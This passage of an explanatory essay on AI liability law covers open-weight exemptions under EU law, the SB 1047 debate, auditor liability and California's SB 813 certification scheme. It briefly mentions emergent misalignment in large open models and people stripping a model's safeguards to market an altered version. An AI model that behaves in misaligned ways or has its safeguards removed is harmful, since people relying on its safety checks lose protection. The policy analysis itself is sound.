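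Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the July attack.

### Who is responsible for open weights?

Liability could also deprive researchers of some of the open-weight models they depend on. A developer can fix a model on its own servers and watch for misuse, but it can't do this with copies people have downloaded. If it might have to pay for harm people cause with those copies, it may decide to keep the weights private. Nobody outside the company could then repeat an experiment like Schreiber and Goldstein's on that model.

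The AI Act includes protections for research and open releases. It doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most research and testing before a model goes on the market. Developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest open models, where researchers have found the clearest signs of emergent misalignment, are therefore the least likely to qualify for the exemption.

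Someone who only fine-tunes such a model is unlikely to be treated as its new provider. Under Commission guidance, that happens only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than most academics could afford.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts model weights for other researchers probably qualifies. A company may not qualify if it gives weights away to attract customers for its paid services, or if its licence restricts how people use the model. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable to anyone the product injures.

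In Europe, a person who removes a model's safeguards and markets the altered version can also become liable as its manufacturer, which gives the original developer some protection. In the United States, a court would probably ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse and whether it took reasonable precautions. The developer would argue that the criminal who misused the model caused the harm.

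### The argument over SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill debated in California in 2024, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued them for violations. Opponents such as Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that companies would stop releasing weights if they feared liability for other people's changes to their models, and that academic research would suffer.

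Supporters, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thought the bill was the minimum needed to regulate a dangerous technology. It covered only very expensive models, and the legislature had narrowed it in response to complaints. Developers wouldn't have had to shut down copies outside their control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model could have become responsible for the new version.

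Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Because it never took effect, nobody can measure how it would have changed open releases. The supporters were right that almost no academic would have met its thresholds. The opponents' better argument was that a professor with no legal duties under the bill could still have lost access to new models if developers released fewer of them openly.

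Legal risk has limited access to model weights before. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern seems to have been data protection, not liability for harm, but researchers in the EU still lost the right to use weights that Americans could download.

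The closest evidence on liability comes from medicine. When patients sued over faulty jaw implants around 1990, they also sued the supplier of the raw material, and several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared implants with other medical technologies in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* and found a large fall in new implant patents. In 1998 Congress gave the suppliers legal protection. The comparison with AI is loose, because implants were a tiny market for those suppliers, while an AI developer may have strong commercial reasons to release weights. The implant case does show how liability for one company can hold back other people's research. There is still no clear case of a developer cancelling an open release for fear of a damages claim.

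### If the auditor gets it wrong

Auditors can be careless too. An auditor that nobody can sue loses little by approving a weak safety case, especially for a client that might hire it again. But if everyone harmed by a model can sue its auditor, a single claim could bankrupt the auditor. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a claim of that size would be about 14 times the funding METR announced in August 2026. Only large firms could buy much insurance against such a claim, so the groups that know most about testing AI might leave audits to accountants.

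Financial auditing has had both problems. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal left four large firms auditing most big companies. Germany caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence, but raised the cap after auditors failed to detect a huge fraud at the payments company Wirecard.

California relies mainly on professional discipline. Under AB 1405, the state can remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, and individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors must also tell the company about any material gaps in their access, which makes it harder for either side to claim later that the audit covered everything. Licensed accountants satisfy many of these rules by following their own profession's standards, which avoids duplication but gives accounting firms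 an advantage over small research groups.

Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it. They would protect auditors and safety researchers from some lawsuits if they follow established best practices, without creating a "liability gap" that leaves harm uncompensated. Capping damages for honest mistakes, while keeping full liability for fraud or recklessness, would fit this approach, and victims could still recover the rest from the developer. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude.

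### Should a certificate protect the developer?

SB 813 originally offered developers more legal protection in return for outside scrutiny. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an early version, under which private organizations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

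The early version would have given companies a strong reason to hire evaluators. In the $2 million test example, a certificate would have reduced what the developer expected to pay for any defect the test missed. Evaluators would have had steadier work and more money to improve their methods.

But developers would have chosen their certifiers, and each certifier would have proposed its own plan for reducing risk. If two certificates give the same protection, a company has an incentive to buy the one that is easier to get. The attorney general's approval would have limited this only if officials could recognize a weak test. Gujarat's pollution audits failed under a similar arrangement. An injured person would also have had to overcome the presumption with evidence held mostly by the developer.

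A later version addressed part of this problem. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. Legislators removed the commission as well. Verification organizations will now propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply to the state.

The final rule on lawsuits is the better one while tests are so unreliable. A court can weigh an audit by how recent and thorough it was and whether it covered what failed. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, would have given a court no information about the gap in the biological filters. If legislators offer stronger protection later, they should limit it to the risks the auditor tested, end it when the model changes substantially, and deny it to any company that withheld relevant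 evidence from the auditor.
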